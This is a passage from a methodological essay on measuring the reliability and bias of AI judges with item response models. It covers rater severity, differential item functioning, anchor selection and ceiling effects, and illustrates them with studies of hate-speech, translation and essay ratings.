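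| Marginal reliability | Variance of the quality estimates, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty | .70 or more is acceptable |
| Breadth ratio | Gap in median quality between the top-scored and bottom-scored pieces, divided by the same gap for humans | 1 means the same breadth as humans |
| Wasserstein distance | How far, on average, the judge's quality estimates would have to move to match the human distribution | 0 means identical distributions |

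No judge met the first two limits on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on six of the 20 criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash on three and the smaller Qwen3 on none. On images, reliability was high (.80 to .96), but every judge failed the prompt consistency test. Reliability was lowest (.34 to .53) for whether a dialogue was understandable. That criterion allowed only two answers, which leaves little room to distinguish between dialogues.

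In follow-up tests on the dialogues, more detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to wording. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised reliability to at least .90 for all seven judges on the three criteria tested, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

The first diagnostic misses changes in severity that shift every score equally. If a typing error in the prompt made a judge lower every score by exactly one point, the same pieces would still share a score, and quality would vary just as much within each group. The judge would pass with a perfect 0 despite being much more severe. The fitted thresholds would show the change, so they should be compared separately across prompts.

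The reliability estimate can also be too high. The four prompts differ in only a few characters or words, and Choi and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 0. A judge that misreads an answer under one prompt will probably misread it under all four, and the item response model will count this repeated error as agreement about quality.

### Can separate fits reveal a difference in level?

The other two diagnostics compare each judge with humans. The breadth ratio was above 1 in 136 of 140 cases and reached 4.40. The Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.15 to 0.61. Choi and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 with a large distance as a sign that a judge is systematically more lenient or strict than humans.

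This reading fails because nothing in the scores fixes the model's zero point. In their appendix, Choi and colleagues set it with a standard normal prior for quality, which assumes that the qualities average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If separate human and AI fits use the same prior, both sets of qualities average about 0, however lenient the judge is.

If a judge scores every piece exactly one point higher than the humans do, and the scale has room for the extra point, the pieces stay in the same order and the same groups. The fit therefore produces the same qualities and attaches each threshold to a score one point higher. The breadth ratio is 1 and the distance is 0, values that indicate perfect alignment even though the judge is one point too lenient.

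A small part of the difference still affects the quality estimates, because the thresholds also have a standard normal prior. Under these priors, the estimated qualities and thresholds must together add up to zero. If a lenient judge scored 1,600 summaries with four prompts, each with four thresholds averaging −2, the thresholds would total −32. The average quality would then be 32 / 1,600 = 0.02, which is far too small to explain the reported distances.

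Those distances must therefore come mostly from the shape and spread of the distributions. Noise alone can make the spreads differ, because the model pulls uncertain estimates toward zero. If reliability were .90 for a judge and .40 for the humans, the standard deviations of their quality estimates would be about 0.95 and 0.63. For normal distributions, that gives a distance of 0.25 even with no difference in leniency. The difference in reliability would also tend to push the breadth ratio above 1, so a high ratio does not show that a judge perceives a wider range of quality than people do.

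The thresholds in the separate fits do contain information about leniency. Since the humans and the judge scored the same pieces, giving both sets of qualities the same average is a reasonable way to link the two scales. A judge more lenient than the humans will then have lower thresholds. Choi and colleagues avoid comparing thresholds because some judges never use certain scores, and a threshold next to an unused score cannot be estimated. Thresholds can still be compared where the humans and the judge use the same scores. A joint fit, with one quality for each piece and separate thresholds for humans and the judge, would be more direct. The difference in average raw scores is a simple check on either result.

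A joint fit makes sense only if humans and the judge measure roughly the same quality, because adjusting thresholds cannot put raters who measure different things on one scale. Choi and colleagues tested this by plotting the judges' quality estimates against human scores. For the summaries they plotted, every judge's estimates rose steadily with the human score. For the quality of edited images, the estimates leveled off or fell, and the correlation between human and AI scores was close to zero.

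### Checking the fit

After estimating the model, an analyst can compare each score with the model's prediction. The usual check squares the difference and divides it by the variance the model predicts. In the three-score example, the rater of severity 0 has an expected score of 1.40 and a variance of 0.37. A score of 2 gives a value of about 1.0, but a score of 0 gives 5.4. Outfit is the average of these values over all of a rater's scores. Infit gives more weight to scores with higher predicted variance, so a few unexpected scores on very good or very bad work affect it less.

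Both values should be close to 1. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5. A higher value suggests erratic scoring, and a lower one means that the scores vary less than the model predicts, as they might if a rater mostly uses the middle of the scale. Severity alone doesn't affect these values, because the model already accounts for it.

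Another check is whether each threshold is higher than the one before. If one isn't, some middle score won't be the most likely at any level of quality, and the usual remedy is to merge neighboring answer options. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the nine AI models' ratings, the thresholds were out of order for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic for any number of raters) of .76. Strong agreement therefore does not show that a scale works as intended.

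### When AI judges share errors

Both models assume local independence, which means that given quality, severity and the other terms, one rater's error does not help predict another's. AI judges may violate this assumption because they are trained on similar text, often with similar methods.

If the errors of ten judges have a correlation of .5, their average score is only as precise as the average from 1.8 independent judges. A model that treats the ten as independent therefore gives standard errors less than half the size they should be. Adding more judges helps little, because even the average from an unlimited number would be only as precise as the average from two independent ones.

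Sachdeva and Boudol's results suggest that such errors are real. Their nine models agreed with one another more than humans did on nine of the ten questions, which could be partly because the models were less noisy than people. But on whether a comment was hate speech overall, the models had some of their highest agreement with one another (.86) and their lowest average agreement with the median human answer (a weighted kappa of .70). Based on examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that models apply the label to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group. The AI marks in the British study of psychology essays showed a similar pattern.

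In a joint fit, shared errors can also change what "quality" means. If ten AI judges and two humans score every essay, and all the AI judges overrate long essays, the model will treat length as part of quality, and the humans' scores will fit badly. Fit statistics cannot show who is right, because they measure departures from a pattern that the majority sets. Estimating quality from the human scores first, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, keeps the AI scores from changing what it means. The AI judges' standard errors will still be too small unless the analysis allows for their shared errors, for example by treating them all as one rater.

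### Can the estimates be trusted on AI data?

Even a suitable item response model can give poor results if the software cannot estimate it well. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this for benchmarks, where AI models are the test-takers. Benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams. AI models' abilities may also be skewed or clustered, whereas standard methods often assume a normal distribution.

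Jiang and colleagues used realistic values from six benchmarks to simulate results under 18,000 sets of conditions. They compared four estimation methods across three item response models. Traditional methods could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them, but sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few AI models or abilities were not normally distributed.

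In rating projects, the pieces of work take the place of the test-takers and the raters take the place of the questions. There are often hundreds of pieces and only a handful of raters, so each rater's severity is estimated from many scores but each piece's quality from only a few. The warning about distributions applies more directly, because the output of good AI systems may bunch near the top of the scale, and a normal prior would then describe it poorly.

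A project can run the same kind of test on its own design before collecting any scores. The analyst invents qualities and severities, simulates scores with the planned overlaps between raters, and checks whether the software recovers the severities. Repeating this with qualities bunched near the top, or with errors shared by several AI judges, shows how much the results depend on assumptions that the real scores may not meet.

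## When severity depends on what is being scored

The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that a constant severity may be unrealistic, because raters can be harsher on some work than on other work. A rater whose severity changes with the kind of work or the criterion shows differential rater functioning. For example, an AI judge might match humans on short answers but score long ones more strictly, or be lenient about grammar and strict about evidence.

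The tests for whether severity depends on what is being scored come from exams and questionnaires, where the related problem is called differential item functioning, or DIF. A question shows DIF if it works differently for different groups at the same latent level. *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of climbing stairs. Two equally able children may have different chances of success if only one of them has had stairs to practice on.

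The comparison has to be between answers of equal quality. An AI judge that gives long answers lower scores isn't necessarily stricter about them, because the long answers may be worse.

### Constant and growing differences

Suppose an AI judge passes or fails answers whose quality, in logits, is known from human scores. On short answers, its log-odds of passing an answer equal that answer's quality. The table shows two ways it could be stricter on long answers.

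| Quality | Short answers passed | Long answers passed, constant difference | Long answers passed, growing difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 38% |

The constant difference, 1 logit at every level of quality, is uniform DIF. The growing difference, which rises from 0.5 logits at quality −1 to 1 at quality 0 and 1.5 at quality 1, is non-uniform DIF.

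Overall pass rates can hide both. If every short answer had quality 0 and every long one had quality 1, the judge with the constant difference would pass half of each.

### Testing for a difference

Stanford AIMS Lab describes a logistic-regression test for benchmark questions that may favor one family of AI models. Adapted to the two kinds of answer, the equation is

log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × quality + β₂ × long + β₃ × quality × long

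where "long" is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. The test adds the terms in stages:

1. Fit the equation with quality alone, which assumes that equally good answers have the same chance whatever their length.
2. Add β₂, which allows a constant difference.
3. Add β₃, which allows the difference to change with quality.

At each stage, the analyst doubles the increase in the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the equation predicts the scores. If the result is above 3.84, the new term is significant at the 5% level.

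If each percentage in the table is based on 100 answers, adding β₂ gives about 30 for the constant difference, and adding β₃ gives almost 0. The estimate of β₂ is close to −1, the true difference. For the growing difference, adding β₃ gives about 4.4, only just above the limit, even though the judge is three times as strict in logits on the best long answers as on the worst. Detecting such patterns therefore takes more data than detecting a constant difference.

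The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts answers into levels of quality, compares short and long answers within each level, and combines the results into one odds ratio:

Σ (short passed × long failed / total) / Σ (short failed × long passed / total)

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The constant difference in the table gives a ratio of 2.7, which is 1 logit, and the growing difference gives 2.8, so you can't tell them apart from the ratio alone.

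Item response tests compare a model in which the judge has the same severity and discrimination for short and long answers with one in which these can differ. If allowing separate severities improves the fit, the judge's scoring of short and long answers differs by a constant amount, and if allowing separate discriminations improves it, the difference changes with quality.

All of these tests depend on matching answers of equal quality. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, note that matching on an observed score isn't the same as matching on the latent level, which here is the answer's true quality. Suppose long answers are better on average, and the human scores used for matching contain some error. A long answer with a human score of 6 is then probably slightly better than a short answer with a 6, so the judge will seem lenient on long answers even if it is equally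 severe on both.

### One correction for two kinds of answer

In the constant-difference case, the judge is as strict as humans on short answers and 1 logit stricter on long ones. If half of the answers are long, a model that gives the judge a single severity will estimate it at about 0.5 logits, and the correction will add 0.5 logits to every answer. The table shows the effect on two equally good answers.

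| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 1 |
| Judge's estimate, uncorrected | 1 | 0 |
| After adding 0.5 to both | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After adding 0 to short answers and 1 to long ones | 1 | 1 |

The single correction leaves half the error in the long answer's score and adds an equal error to the short answer's score, which was correct before. The gap between the two is still 1 logit, so any ranking that mixes short and long answers is as unfair as without the correction.

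The estimated severity also depends on the mix of answer lengths. If 80% of next year's answers are long, the estimate will rise to about 0.8, and the judge will seem stricter even though it hasn't changed.

### The choice of anchors

In this example, human scores fix the quality of each answer. But analysts often have to estimate quality, severity and DIF together from the same scores, which makes the reasoning circular.

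Suppose humans and an AI judge score the same essays on accuracy, structure, evidence and clarity. If the judge is 1 logit stricter than the humans on all four criteria, its estimated severity is 1 logit. A DIF test finds nothing, because these tests detect only strictness that varies across criteria.

Suppose the judge matches the humans on accuracy and structure but is 1 logit stricter on evidence and clarity. To separate severity from DIF, the analyst has to choose anchors, which here are criteria assumed to work the same way for both kinds of rater.

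| Judge's extra strictness, in logits | Anchors: accuracy and structure | Anchors: evidence and clarity | No anchors, average set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Structure | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Evidence | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Clarity | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Overall severity | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

Adding the overall severity to each criterion's value gives the same totals in every column, so all three versions predict the same scores. Yet the first version describes a judge who is fair overall but too strict about evidence and clarity, while the second describes one who is strict overall but too lenient about accuracy and structure.

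If the humans and the judge scored the same essays, the choice of anchors changes only the description. If they scored different essays, the bottom row could instead be a difference in essay quality. The essays the judge scored might be as good as the ones the humans scored, 1 logit worse or half a logit worse, depending on the anchors.

*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) shows how much the choice of anchor questions can matter. In its invented example, pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school take the same three arithmetic questions. The difficulty of the first question relative to the other two differs between the groups. If the other two are the anchors, on the grounds that DIF questions are usually a minority, half of the secondary pupils pass. If the first question is the anchor, because curriculum experts expect both groups to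 find it easy, only about 10% pass. Both versions fit the data equally well.

The same thing happens with real exams. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) finds that almost every question appears to differ between two groups of students with one choice of anchor, but only three differ substantially with another.

Differences between pairs of criteria avoid this problem. In every column of the table, the judge is 1 logit stricter on evidence than on accuracy. *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) therefore tests pairs of questions instead of single ones. This shows which criteria have changed relative to each other, but not which one in the pair changed.

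### Searching for anchors in the data

Purification is a common way to find anchors when nobody knows which criteria to trust. It starts with every criterion as an anchor, removes the ones that show DIF, and repeats the test with the remaining anchors until the set stops changing.

Wallin and Huang use an example with five questions whose true differences between two groups are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. A simple version of purification would work as follows:

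1. The average is 0.28, so the differences appear to be −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32 and 0.52. The fifth question stands out, and the analyst removes it.
2. The average of the remaining four is 0.15, and the fourth question now stands out at 0.45.
3. The remaining three all have a difference of 0, and become the anchors.

The first step made three sound questions appear to favor the opposite group. Hagquist and Andrich (2017), in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, call this artificial differential item functioning (DIF) and recommend dealing with one question at a time. They analyzed 11,068 Swedish ninth-graders' answers to eight questions about complaints such as headaches and poor sleep. At first, five questions showed DIF between boys and girls. Hagquist and Andrich started with stomach ache, which showed the largest difference, and gave it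 separate parameters for each sex before testing again. They ended with four questions that had separate parameters. Sleep and backache no longer showed DIF, but irritability, which had not shown it at first, now did.

Purification works only if the sound criteria outnumber the others or the differences roughly cancel. In the essay example, where two of the four criteria shift by 1 logit, all four appear to be 0.5 logits away from the average, so which one the analyst removes first depends on random error. If three of five criteria shift by the same amount, purification removes the two sound ones and keeps the three that shifted.

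*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that the result can depend on the starting set and the order of the steps. Wallin and Huang also warn that a stable set of anchors isn't necessarily sound, and that ordinary error margins are unreliable when the same data have been used to choose the anchors.

Newer methods estimate all the differences at once and favor solutions in which most of them are zero. But *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) explains that without known anchors, the problem has no unique solution unless the analyst adds an assumption, such as that few questions are affected. Assuming that few are affected is risky for AI judges, which may differ from humans on many criteria. It is safer to use outside evidence, for example by anchoring on a criterion that someone has checked against facts.

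### Nine AI judges of hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol avoided searching for anchors by fixing each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values from human ratings. Their ten questions ask about a comment's sentiment, how respectful, insulting or humiliating it is, whether it presents a group as inferior, attacks or defends that group, dehumanizes it, or calls for violence or mass killing, and whether the comment is hate speech overall.

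In this study, a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful, and a typical human has a severity close to 0. The table shows the severity of all nine AI judges when one prompt contained every question and when each question had its own prompt.

| AI judge | Severity, all questions together | Severity, one question at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | −0.40 |
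| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | −1.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | −0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | below −1 | below −1 |

Asking the questions separately changed little except for MiniMax M2.5, which became much quicker to call comments hateful.

Sachdeva and Boudol then tested whether each judge's severity varied between questions. Of the 90 combinations of judge and question, 30 showed a significant difference. All nine judges were less severe on the overall hate speech question than their other ratings predicted, and they were generally more severe on dehumanization, violence and genocide. These differences are relative to each judge's overall severity. Claude Opus 4.6 has an overall severity of −0.49 logits, so it would be less likely than a human of severity 0 to identify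 a call for genocide only if it were more than 0.49 logits more severe on that question than it is overall.

For example, 65% of humans but only 22% of the AI judges called a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language dehumanizing. When another comment described violence against disabled people, about 88% of each group agreed that it was violent, but 75% of humans and only 11% of the AI judges called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the AI judges read the questions about severe abuse more literally.

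The scale built from the AI ratings alone fits this pattern. It ranked 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of .916, but put the severe questions further from the milder ones. This wider spacing does not depend on where the two scales are lined up. Sachdeva and Boudol lined them up at the question about sentiment, which makes the severe questions look too hard for the AI judges. Lining them up at the question about genocide would instead make the milder questions look too easy.

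The AI judges had disordered thresholds on the severe questions. Human raters also had them on the genocide question, and the corpus's creators had merged its five answers into two.

Severity also varied with the group that a comment targeted. Across nine judges and 14 groups, 82 of the 126 combinations showed a significant difference. All nine judges were more likely to see hatefulness in comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and they were generally less likely to see it in comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely to see hatefulness and the less capable ones more likely. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant. The study's charts also mark results as significant starting at the 10% level, where chance would produce about 13 of the 126 group differences and 9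 of the 90 question differences. The actual numbers are far higher, but some individual results are probably false positives.

Finally, Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that the judges answered the one about genocide first. Most became more severe, but the change was significant only for the four models that scored lowest on a general capability index: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were 1.31 to 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reverse.

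The largest change is about 0.61 logits, for GPT-OSS 120B. It would move that model from −0.76 to about −0.15, slightly closer to the human zero point than GPT-5.4 was in the original order. However, the reversed prompt also left out an example of dehumanization, so question order may not explain the whole change.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. The order effect may be smaller in these, because the more capable models in the study showed no significant change. The group differences appeared in both strong and weak models, so there is less reason to expect them to disappear.

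### Dropping, splitting and correcting

The simplest remedy is to drop the criterion. *State of the psychometric methods* describes a depression questionnaire on which women were more likely than equally depressed men to report crying. Content experts recommended setting the questions about crying aside. But dropping a criterion makes the scores less reliable and leaves part of the work unscored, so an essay grade that no longer covered evidence and clarity would measure something different. A statistical flag alone shouldn't decide whether to drop a criterion. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* reports that a fairness committee reviewed 12 test questions flagged for DIF and recommended removing only six.

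Splitting keeps the criterion but gives it separate parameters for each group, as Hagquist and Andrich did. "Evidence, scored by humans" and "evidence, scored by the AI judge" become two criteria with different difficulties. Splitting hardly lowers reliability, which fell only from .781 to .772 in the Swedish data after four questions were split. However, a split criterion no longer helps to compare the groups, because its difficulty is estimated separately for each one. After the split, the estimated gap between boys and girls shrank by 38%, from 0.578 to 0.359 logits.

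A project can keep one score for each piece by correcting the judge's severity separately for each kind of work. This requires anchors of every kind, and with small samples the correction can be less accurate than no correction. With 50 short and 50 long anchors on the three-point scale used earlier, each separate correction has a standard error of about 0.23 logits. A single correction based on all 100 anchors has a standard error of about 0.16, but it is also wrong for each kind by half the difference between the two severities.

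| True difference in severity between short and long answers | Typical error, one correction | Typical error, separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 logits | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Separate corrections are clearly better when the difference is large and slightly worse when it is small. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the PROMIS-Cancer-Anxiety item bank* cites similar advice to ignore small differential item functioning (DIF) in questionnaires. If the difference is large but there are too few anchors to estimate separate corrections, humans can score the long answers instead.

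If the difference grows with quality, adding a constant isn't enough. The correction also needs a separate discrimination parameter for long answers, and estimating it requires still more anchors, spread across the range of quality.

### Bias or a different standard?

Correcting for a difference in severity treats it as an error. Critics object that it may be a real difference in what raters value, which the correction would erase. Wallin and Huang agree that differential item functioning (DIF) isn't the same as bias, and that someone needs to examine the content of a flagged question.

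Hagquist and Andrich ask whether the cause of the difference is part of what the scores are meant to measure. If girls report feeling low more often only because they are more willing to admit it, the difference has nothing to do with mental health, and it makes sense to correct it. The girls' extra stomach aches may come from menstrual pain. Whether that counts as a psychosomatic problem depends on the definition, which no statistical test can settle.

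By this standard, the effect of question order is an error, because a comment is no more hateful when the question about genocide comes last. The AI judges' literal reading of that question is harder to classify. The question asks whether a comment calls for deliberately killing a large group of people, so the AI judges may be following its wording more closely than the humans did. If so, correcting their answers to match the human ratings would remove that precision along with any mistakes.

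The differences between target groups could arise because the AI judges overrate hatefulness toward Muslims or because the humans who set the scale underrate it. Researchers could help separate these explanations by changing only the group named in a comment and having humans and AI judges rate both versions. Similarly, padding an answer without adding content would show whether a judge penalizes length itself or some other weakness of long answers.

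Which differences to correct also depends on the purpose of the scores. If a school wants to predict the grades its own teachers would give, it should correct every stable difference between the AI judge and the teachers, even where the AI judge applies the rubric more faithfully. If it wants to know how good the essays are, it should correct only the differences it has reason to consider errors, and some of those errors may be in the teachers' scores.

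## Ceiling effects and coarse scales

The corrections described so far assume that better work gets a higher score. When most of the work is good, much of it may score at or near the top of the scale, and the difference between good and excellent work disappears from the scores. This ceiling effect can occur because the scale has no higher score left or because the rater cannot tell excellent work from good work. A longer scale can help with the first problem but not the second.

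### When the scale runs out

Suppose three answers have quality 8, 9.5 and 11, and raters score them on a scale that allows half points but stops at 10. A strict rater subtracts 1 from the quality, and a lenient rater adds 1.5.

| Quality | Strict rater | Lenient rater if the scale had no top | Lenient rater's actual score | Actual score minus 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7 |
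| 9.5 | 8.5 | 11 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 11 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Mean | 8.5 | 11 | 9.83 | 7.33 |

The raters differ by 2.5 points in severity, but their means differ by only 1.33. Knowing the true difference is not enough to repair the scores. Subtracting 2.5 from the lenient rater's scores matches the strict rater's score for the weakest answer but leaves the best answer 2.5 points too low. The lenient rater gave both of the top two answers a 10, so no formula applied to those scores can separate them. The gap between the raters also shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.5 and then to 0 as quality rises, so a test for differential functioning could flag a rater whose severity never changed.

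Tied scores can make an answer's position relative to anchoring vignettes ambiguous. If the vignettes have quality 9 and 11, the strict rater scores them 8 and 10 and puts the answer of quality 9.5 between them, in position 3. The lenient rater gives both vignettes and the answer a 10, so the answer could be in position 2, 3 or 4.

Linear corrections underestimate the stretch when some anchors hit the ceiling. The lenient rater scores anchors of quality 8 and 11 as 9.5 and 10, which gives a stretch of 0.5 / 3 = 0.17 instead of 1. This error also affects work well below the ceiling. A 9 from this rater means quality 7.5, but the correction converts it to 5. Leaving out anchors that got the top score reduces the problem. A censored regression, which treats a 10 as "10 or higher", corrects it more fully.

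A Rasch model cannot give a finite quality estimate for a piece that received only top scores, because a higher quality always makes those scores more likely. On the scale of 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds at −1 and 1, a rater of severity 0 has a 47% chance of giving a 2 at quality 1, 88% at quality 3 and 98% at quality 5. A prior makes the estimate finite but largely determines it. If two such raters both give a 2, the most probable quality is 1.1 when the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and 2.1 when it has a standard deviation of 2.

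Reshaping the scores doesn't recover differences lost at the ceiling. *The patient-doctor relationship questionnaire (PDRQ-9)* converts total scores clustered near the top of the scale to a normal distribution, and finds the new scores most useful for distinguishing among poorer relationships.

Compression toward the middle of the scale, which Sunkavalli found on some essay tasks, is less damaging. As long as the judge still gives better work a higher score, a correction can spread the scores out again.

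### Is the limit in the scale or the rater?

The usual first check for a ceiling effect is to count the maximum scores. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* follows a common medical convention that a ceiling effect exists if more than 15% of people get the maximum. *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* also counts the questions on which two AI systems tied, which shows more directly whether the scores can distinguish the systems.

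In the survey behind *Stakeholder Priorities for Strengthening Sports Medicine Services in Kazakhstan*, 53% of all ratings were the maximum, and 25 of the 100 respondents gave the top score to all 12 topics. Neither count shows whether respondents meant their ratings or clicked through without thinking.

A rater's ceiling can also lie far below the top of the scale. In *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), listeners rated the naturalness of speech from 1 to 5. Recordings of real people averaged 3.70, and the best of 20 synthetic speech systems averaged 3.41. A system that nobody could distinguish from a person would therefore score about 3.7 in this test.

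New judgments can show whether tied scores come from the scale or from the raters. If the same raters compare the tied pieces and keep choosing the same ones, they can tell the pieces apart, and the scale kept them from recording the difference. If their choices look random, raters with more expertise and more time should compare the pieces. If those raters choose consistently, the first raters missed a difference. If they don't, the pieces may be equally good.

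Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had new raters score Russian translations of 497 English passages. Each passage had eight translations, seven by AI systems and one by a person. The passages came from the 2024 evaluation at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), so scores from its raters already existed. The table shows how many groups of translations each set of raters could tell apart statistically.

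| Raters | Median time per translated passage | Errors marked per passage | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Native Russian speakers with advanced English | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The original raters left seven of the eight translations in one group, even though they had a scale from 0 to 100. They also marked only about a fifth of the errors that the professionals found, which suggests that the ceiling came from the raters rather than the scale. Skill and time may not fully explain the difference, because the new raters saw all eight translations together and the professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately. Separating the translations into more groups also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, since the professionals placed the human translation above Claude 3.5's and the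 other new raters did the opposite.

Comparisons can fail for synthetic speech too. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of clips from four commercial systems, with 15 listeners choosing the better clip in each pair. When the listeners were randomly split into two halves, the majority choices of the two halves agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For a collection of speech with audible defects, the majority choices agreed on 81% of pairs.

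Listeners might still hear differences between the commercial clips. If half prefer a slow voice and half a fast one, the votes will split as evenly as if everyone were guessing. Playing the same pair twice to each listener would show whether they have consistent preferences or are guessing.

### Where scores have bunched

Machine translation has some of the clearest ceiling effects. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters gave the top system an average above 98 out of 100 on literary texts in four of the twelve language pairs. The organizers suspect that raters who look for errors give high scores to translations that are correct but miss the author's voice. Bunching near the top of the scale is far from universal, though. The top system for Maasai averaged 11.5 across all kinds of text.

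Ratings of medical answers show a similar pattern. *ChatGPT-4 for addressing patient-centred frequently asked questions in age-related macular degeneration* reports that many answers scored 4 or more out of 5, and lists a possible ceiling effect as a limitation. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers about weight-loss surgery. For clarity, AI answers averaged 4.8 out of 5 and physicians' answers 4.6. For completeness, the averages were 4.5 and 3.4, so the ceiling affected clarity ratings much more than completeness ratings.

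AI judges can bunch their scores even when the work varies. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, AI models rated which details surgeons should report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 81% of its ratings in the top two categories, Gemini 3 Pro put 87% there and GPT-5.2 put 96%. On complications, Claude and Gemini gave all 14 items the maximum, including some that fewer than half of the surgeons endorsed. Because those ratings did not vary, the researchers could not compute a correlation.

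A judge's scores can be so compressed near the top of the scale that they barely distinguish good work from bad, even if they don't reach the maximum. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that GPT-4o's marks followed the line 92.35 + 0.0775 × human mark. On this line, work that humans gave 0 would get about 92 from GPT-4o, and work that they gave 50 would get about 96. Inverting the line to estimate the human mark would turn a 1-point error in GPT-4o's mark into an error of about 13 points in the estimate.

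### Does the length of the scale matter?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot replies. The AI judges were all models from earlier generations (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B). For each item, the researchers compared the average human score with the average AI score.

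| Scale | Absolute agreement (ICC) | Average gap, as % of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | .853 | 11.1 |
| 0–10 | .805 | 12.2 |
| 0–100 | .840 | 11.5 |

The 0–5 scale gave only slightly higher agreement than the 0–100 scale. With 150 items, each coefficient has a standard error of roughly .02. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–100 giving the highest agreement for sentence similarity and 0–10 for chatbot replies.

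Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the result is not evidence for coarse scales. With steps of 0.05, a 0–5 scale is as fine as a 0–100 scale in whole numbers. The study tested how raters respond to the range of numbers, and it found no simple trend, since the middle range did worst.

Agreement also varied widely between tasks, which the overall figure doesn't show. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was .905 for sentence similarity but only .517 for chatbot replies. Yet chatbot replies had the smallest average gap of the six tasks, at 8.5% of the scale. We would expect this if most replies had similar scores, because the two averages would then be close even if they ranked the replies differently.

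Converting scores to a short whole-number scale can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose humans give three answers 91, 95 and 99 out of 100, and an AI judge gives them 99, 95 and 91. Dividing by 20 and rounding turns all six scores into 5s. The human and AI scores now match perfectly, although the original scores ranked the answers in opposite orders. Researchers should therefore check how many different scores the raters gave before choosing a short scale for its high agreement.

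Newer judges may be less sensitive to a scale's numeric range. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compared a five-point scale with an arbitrary one from 0.74 to 1.48 and found that, after conversion to a common range, more capable judges' scores generally differed less between the two scales.

### Harder tasks, stricter criteria and better anchors

Harder tasks give good systems more chances to fail. *HardMTBench* (2026) tested 22 translation systems on difficult specialist texts. For Chinese to English, the systems' average scores from an AI judge had a standard deviation of 5.24 points, compared with 2.29 on an older, easier benchmark. A wider spread helps distinguish systems only if the noise in their averages doesn't grow as much.

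For *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), people checked one system's translations of two WMT test sets and found major errors in 15.8% of passages from the 2024 set and 24.0% from the 2026 set. The later set was not harder in every language, since the share fell from 29.9% to 19.3% for Korean. The two checks also took place in different months with somewhat different raters.

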